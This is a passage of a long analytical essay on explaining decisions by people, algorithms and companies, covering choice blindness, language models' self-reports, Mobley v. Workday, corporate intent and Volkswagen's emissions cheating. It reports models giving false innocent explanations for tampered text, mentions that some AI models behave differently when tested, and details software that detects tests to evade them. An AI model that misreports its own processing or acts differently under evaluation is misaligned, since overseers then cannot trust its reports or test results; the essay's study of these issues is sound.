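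| Decision | Human, rated at once | Algorithm, rated at once | Human, after explaining | Algorithm, after explaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of reoffending | 5.35 | 3.96 | 3.22 | 3.03 |
| Video interview | 5.92 | 4.15 | 3.74 | 2.94 |
| Medical scan | 4.69 | 3.17 | 2.94 | 2.61 |

People felt they understood the human much better until they tried to explain how the human did it. Most of the gap then disappeared, although people still rated their understanding of recruiters 0.8 points higher.

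Bonezzi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to projection, meaning that people imagine how they would make the decision and assume that the judge does much the same. In a further experiment, they told some participants that ordinary people are good at predicting who will reoffend, and others that ordinary people are bad at it. The first group had a stronger illusion of understanding the judge, but not of understanding the algorithm. People who first listed how they differed from a radiologist lost most of their illusion of understanding radiologists.

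These experiments measured how well people felt they understood a decision, and nobody checked whether their projections were correct. Projection could still be useful if the judge's mind does resemble the participant's. The low ratings after explaining show that people cannot describe the process in detail, but they might still predict its results fairly well. The double standard that Zerilli and colleagues describe therefore rests partly, but perhaps not entirely, on an illusion.

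### Reasons that bind later conduct

Some philosophers accept that people misdescribe the causes of their decisions but deny that people are as opaque as machines, because giving a reason is partly a commitment. A recruiter who turns down an applicant for lack of experience has told her colleagues what to expect of her. If she hires someone with even less experience the following week, they will call her inconsistent. To avoid this, she starts paying attention to experience, so even if her reason was false when she gave it, it becomes true of her later decisions. These philosophers call this "mindshaping", because people shape their minds to fit what they have said about them.

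Choice blindness research offers some evidence that explaining a choice one did not make can change later preferences. In a follow-up study, participants who accepted a swapped face and explained why they liked it tended to choose that face when they saw the pair again. Another study falsely told people that they had rated a political statement in a way that supported the opposite view. Many accepted the feedback and defended the new position. The change persisted a week later, especially among those who had given reasons for it.

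Many programs that explain AI decisions have no comparable effect. A common kind makes small changes to an opaque model's input, records how the output changes, and fits a simple approximation to the results. Suppose a model predicts reoffending mainly from ethnicity, but the explanation program names age as the main factor because the two are correlated in the records. The explanation does not change the model, which keeps using ethnicity until a programmer discovers the error. A human official who claimed to rely on age would be under some pressure to start doing so.

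The follow-up studies are weaker evidence than they first appear. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* suggests that many participants knowingly changed their minds or forgot their first choice, and it cites other experiments that did not find the same lasting effect. The studies also show people sticking to a choice, not necessarily acting on the reason they gave. A participant who picks the dark-haired woman twice may not care about dark hair. The philosophers also infer that most stated reasons must be reliable because people seldom accuse each other of inconsistency, but people can criticise only the inconsistencies they see. A recruiter who always mentions experience may never look inconsistent, even if an implicit bias determines whose experience impresses her.

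Mindshaping also affects only later decisions. It could make a judge more predictable in next year's cases, particularly if she has to publish her reasons and lawyers quote them back to her. But it doesn't help a prisoner she has already sentenced, because the reason she gave may still not be the real reason for his sentence. This limit matters less to regulators, who care mostly about future conduct, than to a court deciding whether someone has been wronged.

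Large language models fit this contrast less neatly, since the model that makes a decision can also write the explanation, which then remains in the text the model processes next. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) reports that a model changed its answer less often when it could see its own earlier answer. When the researchers attributed the earlier answer to another model, the model changed its answer about a third of the time whether or not it could see the earlier one. Sticking to its own answer resembles a commitment, but pressure from a user easily overcomes it. Wu had language models choose the better of two texts and then pressed them to change their choice, which the typical model did about 91% of the time. A commitment made in one conversation also doesn't normally carry over to the next unless the system has a memory,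 and there is no colleague to complain if the model is inconsistent.

### Models' accounts of their own output

Wu also tried the card trick on fifteen language models. Each model chose between two answers and gave its reasons, and Wu then thanked it for choosing the other one. Nine models accepted the false claim in at most 1.5% of trials, and the other six in between 4% and 33%. The nine did far better than Wu's human participants, but the models had an easier test because they could still see their original choice. When Wu had the models choose without giving reasons, four of the fifteen became significantly easier to fool. DeepSeek-R1 changed the most, from 1.5% to 51.7%, while six models remained almost impossible to fool. Wu suggests that some models only compare the false claim with their earlier reasoning, while others go back to the two answers. In both cases the models were checking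 a record, as an official might consult her file.

Cetoli (2026), in *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, removed that advantage by changing the record. He asked 19 open-weight models simple factual questions, and whenever a model wrote "the", his program replaced it with an unrelated word such as "scarf" before the model continued. He ran 10,100 trials on each model.

Cetoli measured the models' internal reaction by surprisal. If a model gives the next word a probability p, the surprisal of that word is

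s = −ln p,

so an improbable word has a high surprisal. He left out the inserted word and averaged the surprisal over the next eight tokens, which are words or parts of words. Then he compared the result with the model's average when it answered the same question undisturbed. Surprisal rose in all 19 models, by between 0.06 and 0.54. A rise of 0.54 means that the tokens had become less probable by a typical factor of about 1.7, since e^0.54 ≈ 1.7.

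Individual models remarked that a word was out of place in 1% to 46% of their replies, but fewer than 0.1% of all replies stated that a word had been replaced. Many replies gave an innocent explanation instead. In one, a model blamed the user for a typing mistake, and in another, a model apologised for writing "rowboat" and supplied the phrase it had supposedly meant. The model with the largest internal reaction, gpt-oss-20B, remarked on the word in only 13% of its replies, while Qwen2.5-14B did so in 46% despite a much smaller reaction.

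The result resembles that of the Tübingen experiment, with surprisal in place of pupil size, but it is weaker evidence about self-knowledge. Any strange word makes the text after it harder to predict, so a rise in surprisal doesn't mean that the model had information about the tampering that it didn't report. A typing mistake is also a sensible guess for a system that has no reason to suspect interference. The models had at most about 72 billion parameters, many of them ran in compressed form, and a panel of other language models classified the replies. Larger commercial systems may do better.

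A more direct test is to alter a model's internal activity so that it represents a particular concept, then see whether the model can report the change. In research that Wu cites, even the best models reported it only about 20% of the time. This is evidence against treating a model's account of itself as testimony about its internal causes, though the test involved artificial interference rather than everyday decisions.

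### Looking inside the system

Investigators need not rely on a machine's own account of its behaviour, which gives machines one clear advantage over people here. Günther and Kasirzadeh suspect that their plane crash example generalises: whenever an artefact malfunctions because of a technical detail, the useful explanation is at the level of its design. They accept that human behaviour sometimes needs this kind of explanation too. If a neurological disorder makes a patient shout obscenities, the disorder explains the shouting better than any intention to insult. But neuroscientists can seldom explain a judge's sentence this way, while engineers can at least examine the program that recommended it. A machine also has no right to privacy, which Günther and Kasirzadeh mention as another possible ground for a double standard.

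Günther and Kasirzadeh argue that some neural networks cannot be truthfully explained in terms of beliefs. For example, a network that decides whether a picture contains a dog might use 1,200 input values for the colours of the pixels. Its decision might depend on one pixel's value raised to the seventh power, divided by the cube of another's and multiplied by several more. No ordinary belief about dogs corresponds to this quantity, so they conclude that only an explanation of the network's design is left. If that explanation is a formula that nobody can interpret, it helps little, and the network is no more transparent to the dog's owner than a human judge would be.

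Investigators can still rerun such a network, which they cannot do with a judge. Cetoli could ask the same question a hundred times with a different inserted word each time, and record the probabilities at every step. The Tübingen researchers had only one attempt at each choice, and their participants grew more suspicious with every swap. A bank could likewise run its model on an application again with only the postcode changed, and the first run would not affect the second. If the postcode affects the result, the developer can retrain the model and repeat the test. A loan officer can promise to ignore postcodes, but neither she nor her manager can check whether she does by giving her the same application afresh.

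This advantage depends on access to the model. Cetoli used open-weight models because his method requires control over each word as the model writes it, which ordinary customers of a commercial chatbot do not have. Recording a model's internal activity is also easier than interpreting it. But the rejected applicant may need only the repeated test, provided the bank has kept the version of the model that turned her down.

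## Hiring discrimination: reviewing outcomes when motives are hidden

A rejected job applicant who asks why may hear a reason she cannot check, and the recruiter who gives it may sincerely believe it and be wrong. Since *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the leading US Supreme Court case, American law has also let her challenge the hiring practice based on its results.

Before the Civil Rights Act of 1964, Duke Power openly confined Black workers to its labour department. Quimbee's *Griggs v. Duke Power Co* notes that the best-paid worker there earned less than the worst-paid worker in any other department. In 1955 the company began to require a high-school diploma for the better departments. It added two aptitude tests in July 1965, on the day Title VII, the Act's employment provisions, took effect. Neither requirement measured the ability to do a particular job, and white employees without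 diplomas who had joined before the 1955 rule were doing their work well. In the 1960 census, 34% of white men in North Carolina had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men.

Willie Griggs and twelve other Black employees sued. The lower courts found no intent to discriminate behind the requirements, and the company paid most of the tuition for workers who wanted to finish school. The Supreme Court accepted that finding but still ruled unanimously for the employees. According to Martin's *Griggs v. Duke Power*, Chief Justice Burger allowed employers to use intelligence tests only if they were "demonstrably a reasonable measure of job performance".

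Lawyers call this kind of claim disparate impact, and intentional discrimination disparate treatment. In a disparate-impact case under Title VII, the workers must first show that a particular practice excludes one group much more than another. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business. A removal firm can test whether applicants can lift heavy boxes, even if more women than men fail, because the job requires it. The firm may still lose if it refuses to adopt another test that would serve it as well and exclude fewer women. As in *Vaughan v. Menlove*, acting honestly is no defence, but here the court examines a pattern of decisions instead of a single act.

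### How large a difference counts

In 1978 federal agencies adopted a rule of thumb, the four-fifths test, for deciding which differences deserve attention. It compares the selection rates of two groups:

ratio = lower selection rate ÷ higher selection rate.

A ratio of hiring rates below 0.8 suggests a disparate impact. Suppose a company hires 60 of 100 applicants from one group and 40 of 100 from another. The ratio is 40% ÷ 60% ≈ 0.67, so the practice fails the test. It would have passed if the company had hired 48 people from the second group.

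The ratio does not depend on the number of applicants. If each group had only ten members and the company hired six from one and four from the other, the ratio would still be 0.67, but moving one job from the first group to the second would close the gap. Courts therefore also consider how unlikely the gap would be by chance, which statisticians express in standard deviations. The gap is about 2.8 standard deviations with a hundred applicants in each group and 0.9 with ten. Courts often treat two or three standard deviations as evidence that chance is not the explanation.

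Very large samples have the opposite problem. If a company hires 50% of a million applicants from one group and 49% of a million from another, the gap is about 14 standard deviations, although the ratio of the two hiring rates is 0.98. A large number of standard deviations shows that a difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference may still be small.

### Implicit bias is not needed for the argument

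Many people attribute unequal hiring to implicit bias, automatic associations that a person may not notice or endorse. Psychologists usually measure it with the Implicit Association Test (1998). In the race version, people use two keys to sort faces and words. Black faces share a key with unpleasant words in one round and with pleasant words in another. Someone who sorts faster when Black faces are paired with unpleasant words gets a score that indicates an automatic preference for white people. Many researchers claim that such preferences influence the decisions even of people who sincerely reject prejudice.

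Scores on the Implicit Association Test predict behaviour only weakly. Greenwald and colleagues (2009), in *Understanding and Using the Implicit Association Test*, combined studies of behaviour towards Black and white people and found an average correlation of about 0.24. Oswald and colleagues (2013), in *Predicting Ethnic and Racial Discrimination*, put the figure for race at about 0.15. A larger analysis by Kurdi and colleagues (2019), covering 36,071 participants and many kinds of social group, found an average of about 0.10. Squaring these correlations shows that the scores account for about 6%, 2% and 1% of the variation in behaviour. Kurdi and colleagues found stronger correlations in studies that matched the test closely to the behaviour.

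Defenders of the test reasonably reply that a small effect can do a lot of harm across millions of decisions, but a court still cannot infer much from one recruiter's score.

Training recruiters until their scores improve may not help either, because they may still hire as they did before. *A Meta-Analysis of Procedures to Change Implicit Measures* (Forscher, Lai et al., 2019) combined 492 studies with 87,418 participants. Many procedures changed the scores, usually by a small amount, but the analysis found no evidence that these changes affected behaviour. Most of the studies lasted only one session, so they don't show whether longer programmes would do better.

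A disparate-impact claim does not depend on this dispute. The Supreme Court decided *Griggs* 27 years before psychologists introduced the test, and Duke Power's diploma rule would have had the same effect regardless of its managers' associations.

### Finding bias with invented applicants

Researchers can detect discrimination more directly with a correspondence audit. They send employers invented applications, vary a detail such as the name at random, and count the replies. Because the names are assigned at random, a consistent difference in replies must come from the names, not the applicants' qualifications.

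Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, sent about 83,000 applications for entry-level jobs at 108 of the largest American companies. They aimed to cover 125 vacancies at each company, across the country, and to send each vacancy eight applications, four with distinctively Black names and four with distinctively white ones. Employers contacted about 25% of the applicants with white names within 30 days and about 23% of those with Black names, a gap of 2.1 percentage points before rounding.

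The ratio of these two rates is about 0.92, so the gap would easily pass the four-fifths test. Kline and colleagues could still attribute it to race, or at least to what employers inferred from the names, which might include social class. The gap also varied widely between companies, and the fifth of companies with the largest racial gaps accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. The researchers identified 23 companies as discriminating against Black applicants, using a method that should keep false alarms to about 5% of the companies identified, or roughly one of the 23. Men and women received similar numbers of replies overall because some companies favoured men and others favoured women.

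None of these findings required questioning a recruiter. The method covers only the first contact, so it does not show who would have got the job, and the results may not apply to senior posts. These gaps remained half a century after *Griggs*, which suggests that disparate-impact law has not solved the problem, though the gaps might have been larger without it.

### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley is a Black man over forty with anxiety and depression. By his account, he has applied for more than a hundred jobs since 2017 at companies that use Workday's personnel software, and none hired him. One company rejected him less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m. He sued Workday in 2023, claiming that its screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability.

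In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California let part of the case proceed. Workday had argued that the discrimination laws did not apply to it as a software vendor. Lin held that a vendor can be liable as an employer's agent if the employer has delegated to it the rejection or advancement of candidates. She had asked Workday's lawyers about a vendor that secretly screens out graduates of historically Black colleges. They agreed that the employer could not be accused of intentional discrimination unless it knew about the screening, so if vendors were exempt, nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination when the employer did not know.

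Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination because Mobley had not plausibly alleged that Workday intended employers to use its tools to discriminate. She let the disparate-impact claims proceed. If American law had required proof of a motive, Mobley's federal case would probably have ended with that ruling.

In May 2025 Lin let Mobley notify other applicants over forty so that they could join his age claim. Her *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) describes one of the tools, Candidate Skills Match, which compares an application with a job posting and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". She treated Workday's AI as a single policy. The applicants could try to prove its overall effect with statistics, even if the effect varied between employers. Her order excludes applicants whom the software screened only by criteria the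 employer had chosen, and she wrote that Workday would be no different from a spreadsheet in that situation.

It is hard to tell how many people the tools have affected. The Spokesman-Review's *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims* reports the company's figure of almost one million applications a day in 2024. Workday also told the court that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its platform during the period of the age claim. Both figures count applications, not people, and include many that no AI scored. More than 11,500 organisations use Workday's software, some only for payroll or accounts, and the company says most of its customers have never used Candidate Skills Match.

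In September 2026, the applicants asked Lin to let them sue on behalf of much larger groups, and they added claims about sex. According to lawyers on *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast from the law firm Duane Morris, the applicants' experts report that rejections of Black applicants exceeded the expected number by more than 18 standard deviations, and rejections of women by more than 15. With so many applications, figures like these could reflect a large gap or a small one. The applicants also point out that many rejections arrived at night or at weekends, which is evidence that software made the decisions but not that it was biased.

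By October 2026 more than 15,000 people had joined the age claim, according to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026). On 10 November Workday asked Lin to refuse the new request and break up the age group. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that recruiters make the decisions and that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the people who joined. It also says that applicants reported the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and nearly 500 that had not.

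This last comparison is weaker than it looks, because people join such a lawsuit after employers have rejected them, so their experiences will look alike whether or not the AI was on. A better comparison would measure the gap between groups of applicants at each set of employers, for example whether applicants over forty did worse relative to younger ones where the AI was on than where it was off. Lin will hear both sides on 9 March 2027, and no court has yet decided whether the tools discriminate.

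### Rerunning the decision

*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2018) takes the most optimistic view of such cases. It argues that algorithms could make discrimination easier to prove because an algorithm, unlike a manager's decision, can be rerun. It divides a hiring algorithm into the trainer, the procedure that learns from past data, and the screener, the finished program that scores new applicants.

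People make the important choices in training a hiring program, and an investigator can examine each of them. A company might train its program to predict which applicants will get good ratings from their managers. If those managers are prejudiced, the program's predictions will reflect their prejudice. Training it to predict sales instead might avoid this. The investigator can also ask which past employees the data cover and which facts about applicants the program receives.

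An investigator can test the screener by rerunning it with one fact changed, as a bank could with an applicant's postcode. Changing the name on a real application from a typically white one to a typically Black one would work like a correspondence audit, but without the uncertainty about what else influenced the recruiter that day. Kline and colleagues needed tens of thousands of applications to measure a gap of two percentage points, but if a program always gives the same score to the same application, two runs are enough to show whether the name affects that applicant's score. A program whose output varies randomly would need more runs.

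Changing a single fact reveals only some kinds of discrimination. Mobley's résumé says that he graduated in 1995 from Morehouse College, a historically Black college for men. A program that ignored his name could still infer his race, sex and approximate age. If the investigator substitutes another college, she changes his education as well as a clue to his race, so a different score would be hard to interpret. A better way to find a disparate impact would be to run the program on thousands of real applications and compare the results for each group. She could then train another version without data on applicants' colleges and measure how much the gap shrinks and how much accuracy the employer loses. That experiment would help a court decide whether the employer had a less discriminatory alternative.

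Kleinberg and colleagues say that these advantages depend on rules that make companies keep the data and the program and open them to inspection. *Mobley v. Workday* shows how difficult inspection can be. According to Workday, two different companies built the three disputed features, and each customer configures them separately. Workday also says that the data it handed over contain no ages, so the applicants' expert could not analyse the age claim. Lin had suggested in 2025 that graduation years might serve as a substitute for ages.

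### Doubts about comparing people with machines

In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi object to treating algorithms as improved versions of human deciders. They describe the comparison as "apples and oranges, not rotten apples to fresh ones". Algorithms favour measurable qualities, so a law school that relies on one may concentrate on test scores and overlook an applicant with unusual experience. People must also decide what the algorithm should aim for, and greater accuracy will not settle that. A program may predict reoffending well, but a judge still needs a theory of punishment to decide how much the prediction should lengthen a sentence.

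These objections matter more to an employer choosing whether to use an algorithm than to a court reviewing one. A disparate-impact case compares groups of applicants who went through the same process, so the court doesn't need to know whether that process resembles human judgment. But it must know what the job requires. Solove and Matsumi's worry applies here too, because a program that accurately predicts managers' ratings may look job-related even when the ratings are a poor measure of good work.

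They also argue that consistent bias can be worse than inconsistent bias. If recruiters at fifty employers have different prejudices, an applicant whom one rejects unfairly may do better with the next, but a single program used by all fifty could reject her everywhere. Kline and colleagues found large differences between companies, which supports this argument, since an applicant could avoid the worst companies if she knew which they were. But consistency also makes bias easier to detect and to correct in one place. Kline and colleagues found smaller racial gaps at companies with more centralised recruiting, which suggests that leaving decisions to many separate managers does little to protect applicants.

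Solove and Matsumi's evidence about human oversight bears most directly on Workday's defence. They cite studies in which people readily deferred to automated systems and overlooked the systems' errors. Wisconsin's highest court requires that judges receive warnings about a program that predicts reoffending, but in one experiment those warnings had no significant effect on participants' decisions. If recruiters defer to a "low" score in the same way, it means little that they make the final decision. Lin's reasoning allows for this, because she asked whether the software took part in the decision, not whether it acted alone.

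### Withdrawing the review of outcomes

The Supreme Court held in *Washington v. Davis* (1976) that the Constitution's equal protection guarantee prohibits only purposeful discrimination. The rule in *Griggs* therefore depends on legislation. In 1989 the Court made disparate-impact cases harder to win by giving workers more of the burden of proof. Congress largely reversed that decision in 1991 and wrote disparate impact into the text of Title VII.

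In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible and required agencies to give its enforcement low priority. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which handles workers' complaints, had filed a brief supporting Mobley in 2024, but in September 2025 the Associated Press reported that the commission would close its pending disparate-impact complaints by the end of the month. In December the Justice Department repealed its rules against disparate impact in programmes it funds. The Supreme Court had ruled in 2001 that private citizens could not sue under such rules, so after the repeal nobody could enforce them.

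A president cannot repeal a statute, so workers can still bring disparate-impact claims under Title VII despite Trump's order. One of the lawyers on the Duane Morris podcast goes too far in describing the order as outlawing the theory, at least for the commission's own cases. Some states have similar laws, and in June 2026 Lin allowed claims under California law to go ahead against Workday, as Law360 reports in *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*.

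But private claims are expensive, especially when experts must analyse millions of applications. The applicants in *Mobley v. Workday* argue that the cost and complexity would make individual lawsuits unrealistic (Hoff, 2026, *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class*). If Lin grants Workday's request to break up the age group, more than 15,000 people will be free to sue separately, but few will probably be able to afford it.

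## Volkswagen's emissions software: how law reaches into a corporation

Many criminal charges depend on intent, as did Derek Mobley's failed claims of intentional discrimination. A company has no mind of its own, so a court can find that it intended something only by attributing a person's intention to it. American courts usually use the intention of an employee. Under a rule called respondeat superior ("let the master answer"), a company is liable for what its employees do within the scope of their jobs and at least partly for its benefit. In civil cases this is vicarious liability. The US Supreme Court extended the rule to crime in *New York Central and Hudson River Railroad Company v. United States* (1909).

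Federal law required railways to publish their freight rates and charge every customer the same. New York Central's published rate for sugar from New York to Detroit was 23 cents per hundred pounds. Its traffic managers secretly agreed to pay back 5 cents of that on a Detroit dealer's sugar, to keep the dealer from shipping it by water. A jury convicted the company and its assistant traffic manager. The manager's fines came to $6,000 and the company's to $108,000.

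The railway argued that its directors had never authorised a crime and that the fine would punish innocent shareholders. The Court answered that a company acts only through its agents, so a company that profits from their acts can be charged with their "knowledge and purposes". It also reasoned that the ban on rebates had not worked while prosecutors could punish only individuals, because the railways kept the benefit. The evidence of guilty purpose was a letter marked private and confidential, a roundabout method of payment and a ledger that had disappeared.

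Respondeat superior has a gap because it requires at least one employee to have the guilty state of mind. Nyquist, Bronstein and Woldemichael (2026) give an example in *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics*. Employee A certifies to a government agency that the company has no conflict of interest with a contractor. Employee B knows of a conflict but has never heard of the certificate. The company has made a false statement, but neither employee has lied. *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm* points out that managers could exploit this gap by keeping departments apart.

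### Adding up what employees know

American courts' best-known chance to close the gap came in a case against the Bank of New England. On 31 occasions in 1983 and 1984, a customer named James McDonough went to the same branch and handed a single teller two to four cheques, each for less than $10,000. Each time he left with more than $10,000 in cash. Banks had to report cash withdrawals of that size, but this one reported none of McDonough's until it received a grand jury subpoena in 1985. Failing to report was a crime only if it was willful, meaning that the bank knew the rule and intended to break it.

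In *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.* (1987), the trial judge told the jurors to add up what the bank's employees knew. If one employee knew one part of the reporting rule, another knew a second part and a third knew the rest, the bank knew all of it. Lawyers call this the collective knowledge doctrine. The bank objected that the instruction would convict it for poor internal communication. The First Circuit, a federal appeals court, approved the instruction and called it necessary for a company that divides its knowledge among departments.

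To convict the bank, the jury had to find willfulness as well as knowledge. The judge said that the jurors could find willfulness if an employee had willfully failed to report or if the bank as an organisation had been flagrantly indifferent to its duties. A teller testified that one head teller, Patricia Murphy, had once deliberately not filed a report because McDonough was "a good customer". Other employees found his withdrawals odd and guessed that he was a bookmaker, but nobody asked whether they should report him. The jury acquitted McDonough, Murphy and another head teller, and convicted the bank.

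NYU's *Getting Comfortable with Collective Knowledge* quotes several critics who object that the doctrine lets prosecutors treat carelessness as crime. Weinstein and Ball, for example, wrote in 1994 that the ruling allows companies to be prosecuted for negligent or reckless acts. Nyquist and colleagues, who work for a law firm that defends companies, think the ruling matters less than its reputation suggests, because the appeals court could rely on Murphy's intent. Their reading is plausible but incomplete, since the testimony about Murphy concerned one occasion and the bank's conviction covered 31. The First Circuit also relied on the staff's failure to ask questions, which it thought a jury could regard as flagrant indifference.

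Later courts have mostly refused to infer a corporation's intent by combining what different employees innocently knew. In a prosecution of Pacific Gas and Electric over pipeline safety, a judge allowed charges based on the conduct of all the company's employees. But at the 2016 trial he told jurors that they could find the company had acted willfully only if a particular employee had. In 2025 the head of the US Justice Department's criminal division said that prosecutors in foreign bribery cases should focus on individual misconduct instead of collective knowledge. Nyquist and colleagues warn that courts may still punish a company that deliberately keeps its employees ignorant.

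The legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis has a different objection to the law. In *Corporate Criminal Minds* (2016), he argues that attributing an employee's state of mind to the company produces results contrary to every major theory of what criminal law is for. In *Functional Corporate Knowledge*, he also objects that courts apply one doctrine of knowledge to all companies, though the significance of knowledge varies with a company's size and industry. The owner of a corner shop probably learns all the facts, but in a large bank somebody has to decide to bring them together, and the decision not to do so may be the real wrong.

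### Software that recognised a test

Some Volkswagen engineers knew that the company's software cheated emissions tests, so the case against Volkswagen did not depend on combining facts that different employees knew innocently. Diesel engines emit nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs and contribute to smog. Regulators used to measure these gases in a laboratory, where a car runs on rollers through a fixed sequence of speeds. Volkswagen's software compared signals such as steering wheel position, vehicle speed and how long the engine had been running with the pattern of an official test. If they matched, it ran the emission controls in full. On the road it turned them down, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit.

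wallstreet-online's *Urteil gegen Ex-Audi-Chef ist rechtskräftig* (2025) describes how this happened at Audi, one of Volkswagen's brands. The group wanted to win over American drivers with "clean diesel", but its engineers had miscalculated, and the cars needed larger tanks for the fluid that cleans the exhaust. Cheating saved the company from fitting them. A head of department, under pressure of time, demanded "intelligent solutions" from his staff. Read alone, that phrase could be an innocent request for better engineering, so a court needs other documents and witnesses to know what he meant.

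The scheme failed because researchers measured the exhaust on the road. In 2013 a West Virginia University team working for the International Council on Clean Transportation put portable instruments in three diesel cars and drove them around California. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, although both had passed laboratory tests. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit.

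Volkswagen blamed technical faults for more than a year and recalled cars for a software update. Californian regulators tested the updated cars and found that they still emitted too much. American regulators then withheld approval of the 2016 models. In August 2015, a Volkswagen employee told the Californians about the emissions software, against his supervisors' instructions. The Environmental Protection Agency issued a notice of violation the following month (Euronews, 2025). Volkswagen admitted that it had installed the software in 11 million cars worldwide (iDNES.cz, *V Mnichově začal další soud ohledně emisního skandálu dieselgate*).

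The limit on nitrogen oxides regulated results, as defenders of outcome review prefer. It failed for years because regulators measured emissions only in the laboratory. The European Union responded by adding road tests in 2017, which required no knowledge of engineers' values. Outcome review of AI could have the same weakness, since some models also behave differently when tested.

Volkswagen's software is also a pre-AI example of failure by copying. heise's *Emissions fraud* describes manipulated control units in millions of cars from all the group's brands. A few engineers' decisions spread to all these cars, just as a flaw in a model's weights spreads to every instance. But copying also made the fraud easier to investigate. Road tests of two Volkswagens gave regulators good reason to suspect nearly half a million American cars. If half a million drivers had each tampered with their own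 exhausts, testing two cars would have revealed almost nothing about the others.

### Fines, prison sentences and the people who talked

Volkswagen pleaded guilty in the United States in 2017 to conspiracy, obstruction of justice and importing goods by false statements. It agreed to pay $2.8 billion in criminal penalties and $1.5 billion in civil penalties, and to accept an independent monitor for three years. It had already agreed to spend up to $14.7 billion, mostly on buying back cars and compensating their owners. Germany has no criminal liability for companies, but prosecutors in Braunschweig collected €1 billion in 2018 under the law on regulatory offences. Only €5 million of this was a fine, and the rest recovered the company's gains. cash.ch's *Gericht kippt Volkswagens Deal mit früherem Audi-Chef* reports that Volkswagen puts the total cost so far at about €33 billion, which is roughly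 €3,000 for each of the 11 million cars.

American courts also sent two employees to prison. James Liang, an engineer who had helped develop the software, pleaded guilty, cooperated with prosecutors and received 40 months. Oliver Schmidt, a manager who had misled regulators, received seven years. Federal agents arrested him at Miami airport as he returned to Germany from a holiday.

The main German verdict came on 26 May 2025, when a Braunschweig court convicted four former managers of fraud. Bloomberg Law's *Four Ex-VW Managers Convicted in Germany Over Diesel Scandal* (2025) reports that Jens Hadler, who had led diesel-engine development, received four and a half years in prison over the sale of more than two million cars. Hanno Jelden, a senior engineer, received two years and seven months. *4 ex-VW managers guilty of fraud over diesel test scandal* (Connor, 2025) reports that the other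 two, a former member of the Volkswagen brand's development board and a former department head, received suspended sentences of 15 and 22 months.

These convictions have been appealed and are not final. cash.ch's *VW-Dieselaffäre* reports the start of a fifth fraud trial, more than eleven years after the scandal broke, with seven defendants and hearings scheduled in Braunschweig until December 2028. Volkswagen's former chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, denies responsibility, and the court has provisionally halted his case because he is unfit for trial. Rupert Stadler, who ran Audi, confessed, and his conviction became final in December 2025. He received a suspended sentence of 21 months and had to pay €1.1 million. The court found that he had stopped the sale of the cars far too late, though he had not ordered the manipulation.

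Investigators could reconstruct the scheme because the company was made up of people whose interests differed from its own. The employee who defied his supervisors in August 2015 had no reason to share their punishment. Liang could hope to shorten his sentence by testifying against his colleagues. About forty employees deleted thousands of documents when they expected an investigation, but the company's own inquiry later recovered many of them, and the deletions became evidence of obstruction. Prosecutors did not have to observe Volkswagen's motives directly, because they could check emails, presentations and the accounts of frightened employees against one another.

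Prosecutors could not reach everyone. Germany does not extradite its citizens to the United States, so Schmidt might have avoided an American prison if he had not gone there on holiday. The people convicted in Braunschweig describe themselves as scapegoats, according to cash.ch's *Dritter Prozess im VW-Dieselskandal mit fünf Angeklagten*. They have an obvious interest in saying so, but prosecutors find it easier to prove what an engineer knew than what a chief executive knew.

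### No soul to damn, no body to kick

An English Lord Chancellor, Lord Thurlow, is supposed to have complained in the eighteenth century that a corporation has no soul to damn and no body to kick. The lawyer John Coffee took the remark as the title of a 1981 article on why fines may fail to control companies. Let G be the gain from an offence, p the probability of punishment and F the fine. A company that cares only about money will obey the law if

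p × F > G.

If detection is unlikely, the fine must be large to deter a crime, but a company cannot pay more than it owns. In Coffee's example, a company worth $10 million could gain $1 million from a crime. If the chance of punishment is below 10%, the expected fine is less than the gain, even if the fine takes everything the company has. A very large fine also hurts workers, customers and shareholders who had no part in the crime.

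Volkswagen was rich enough to pay, but a fine can deter a crime only if it influences somebody beforehand. If its managers had put the chance of exposure at 5% (an invented figure), the eventual cost of €3,000 a car would have been an expected cost of €150, and they would not have paid most of that themselves. Prosecutors in one of the later trials allege that the defendants wanted to increase the company's profits to raise their own salaries and bonuses.

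Former executives can bear a very small share of the cost. In 2021 Volkswagen reached a settlement worth about €288 million with its former executives and their insurers, less than 1% of the €33 billion. Winterkorn was to pay €11.2 million and Stadler €4.1 million. cash.ch reports that a German court has now ruled the shareholders' approval of Stadler's settlement invalid because they had not received enough information about his assets. Much of his contribution was to have come from severance pay that he would receive only if he was not found guilty in any criminal case.

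Earlier penalties had not prevented the fraud. Volkswagen paid $120,000 in 1974 to settle an American complaint about switches that turned off emission controls in some of its cars. In 1998, seven makers of lorry engines agreed to pay $83.4 million in civil penalties over software that let engines pollute more on motorways than in tests. Anyone designing diesel engines for the American market in 2006 could have known about the 1998 case.

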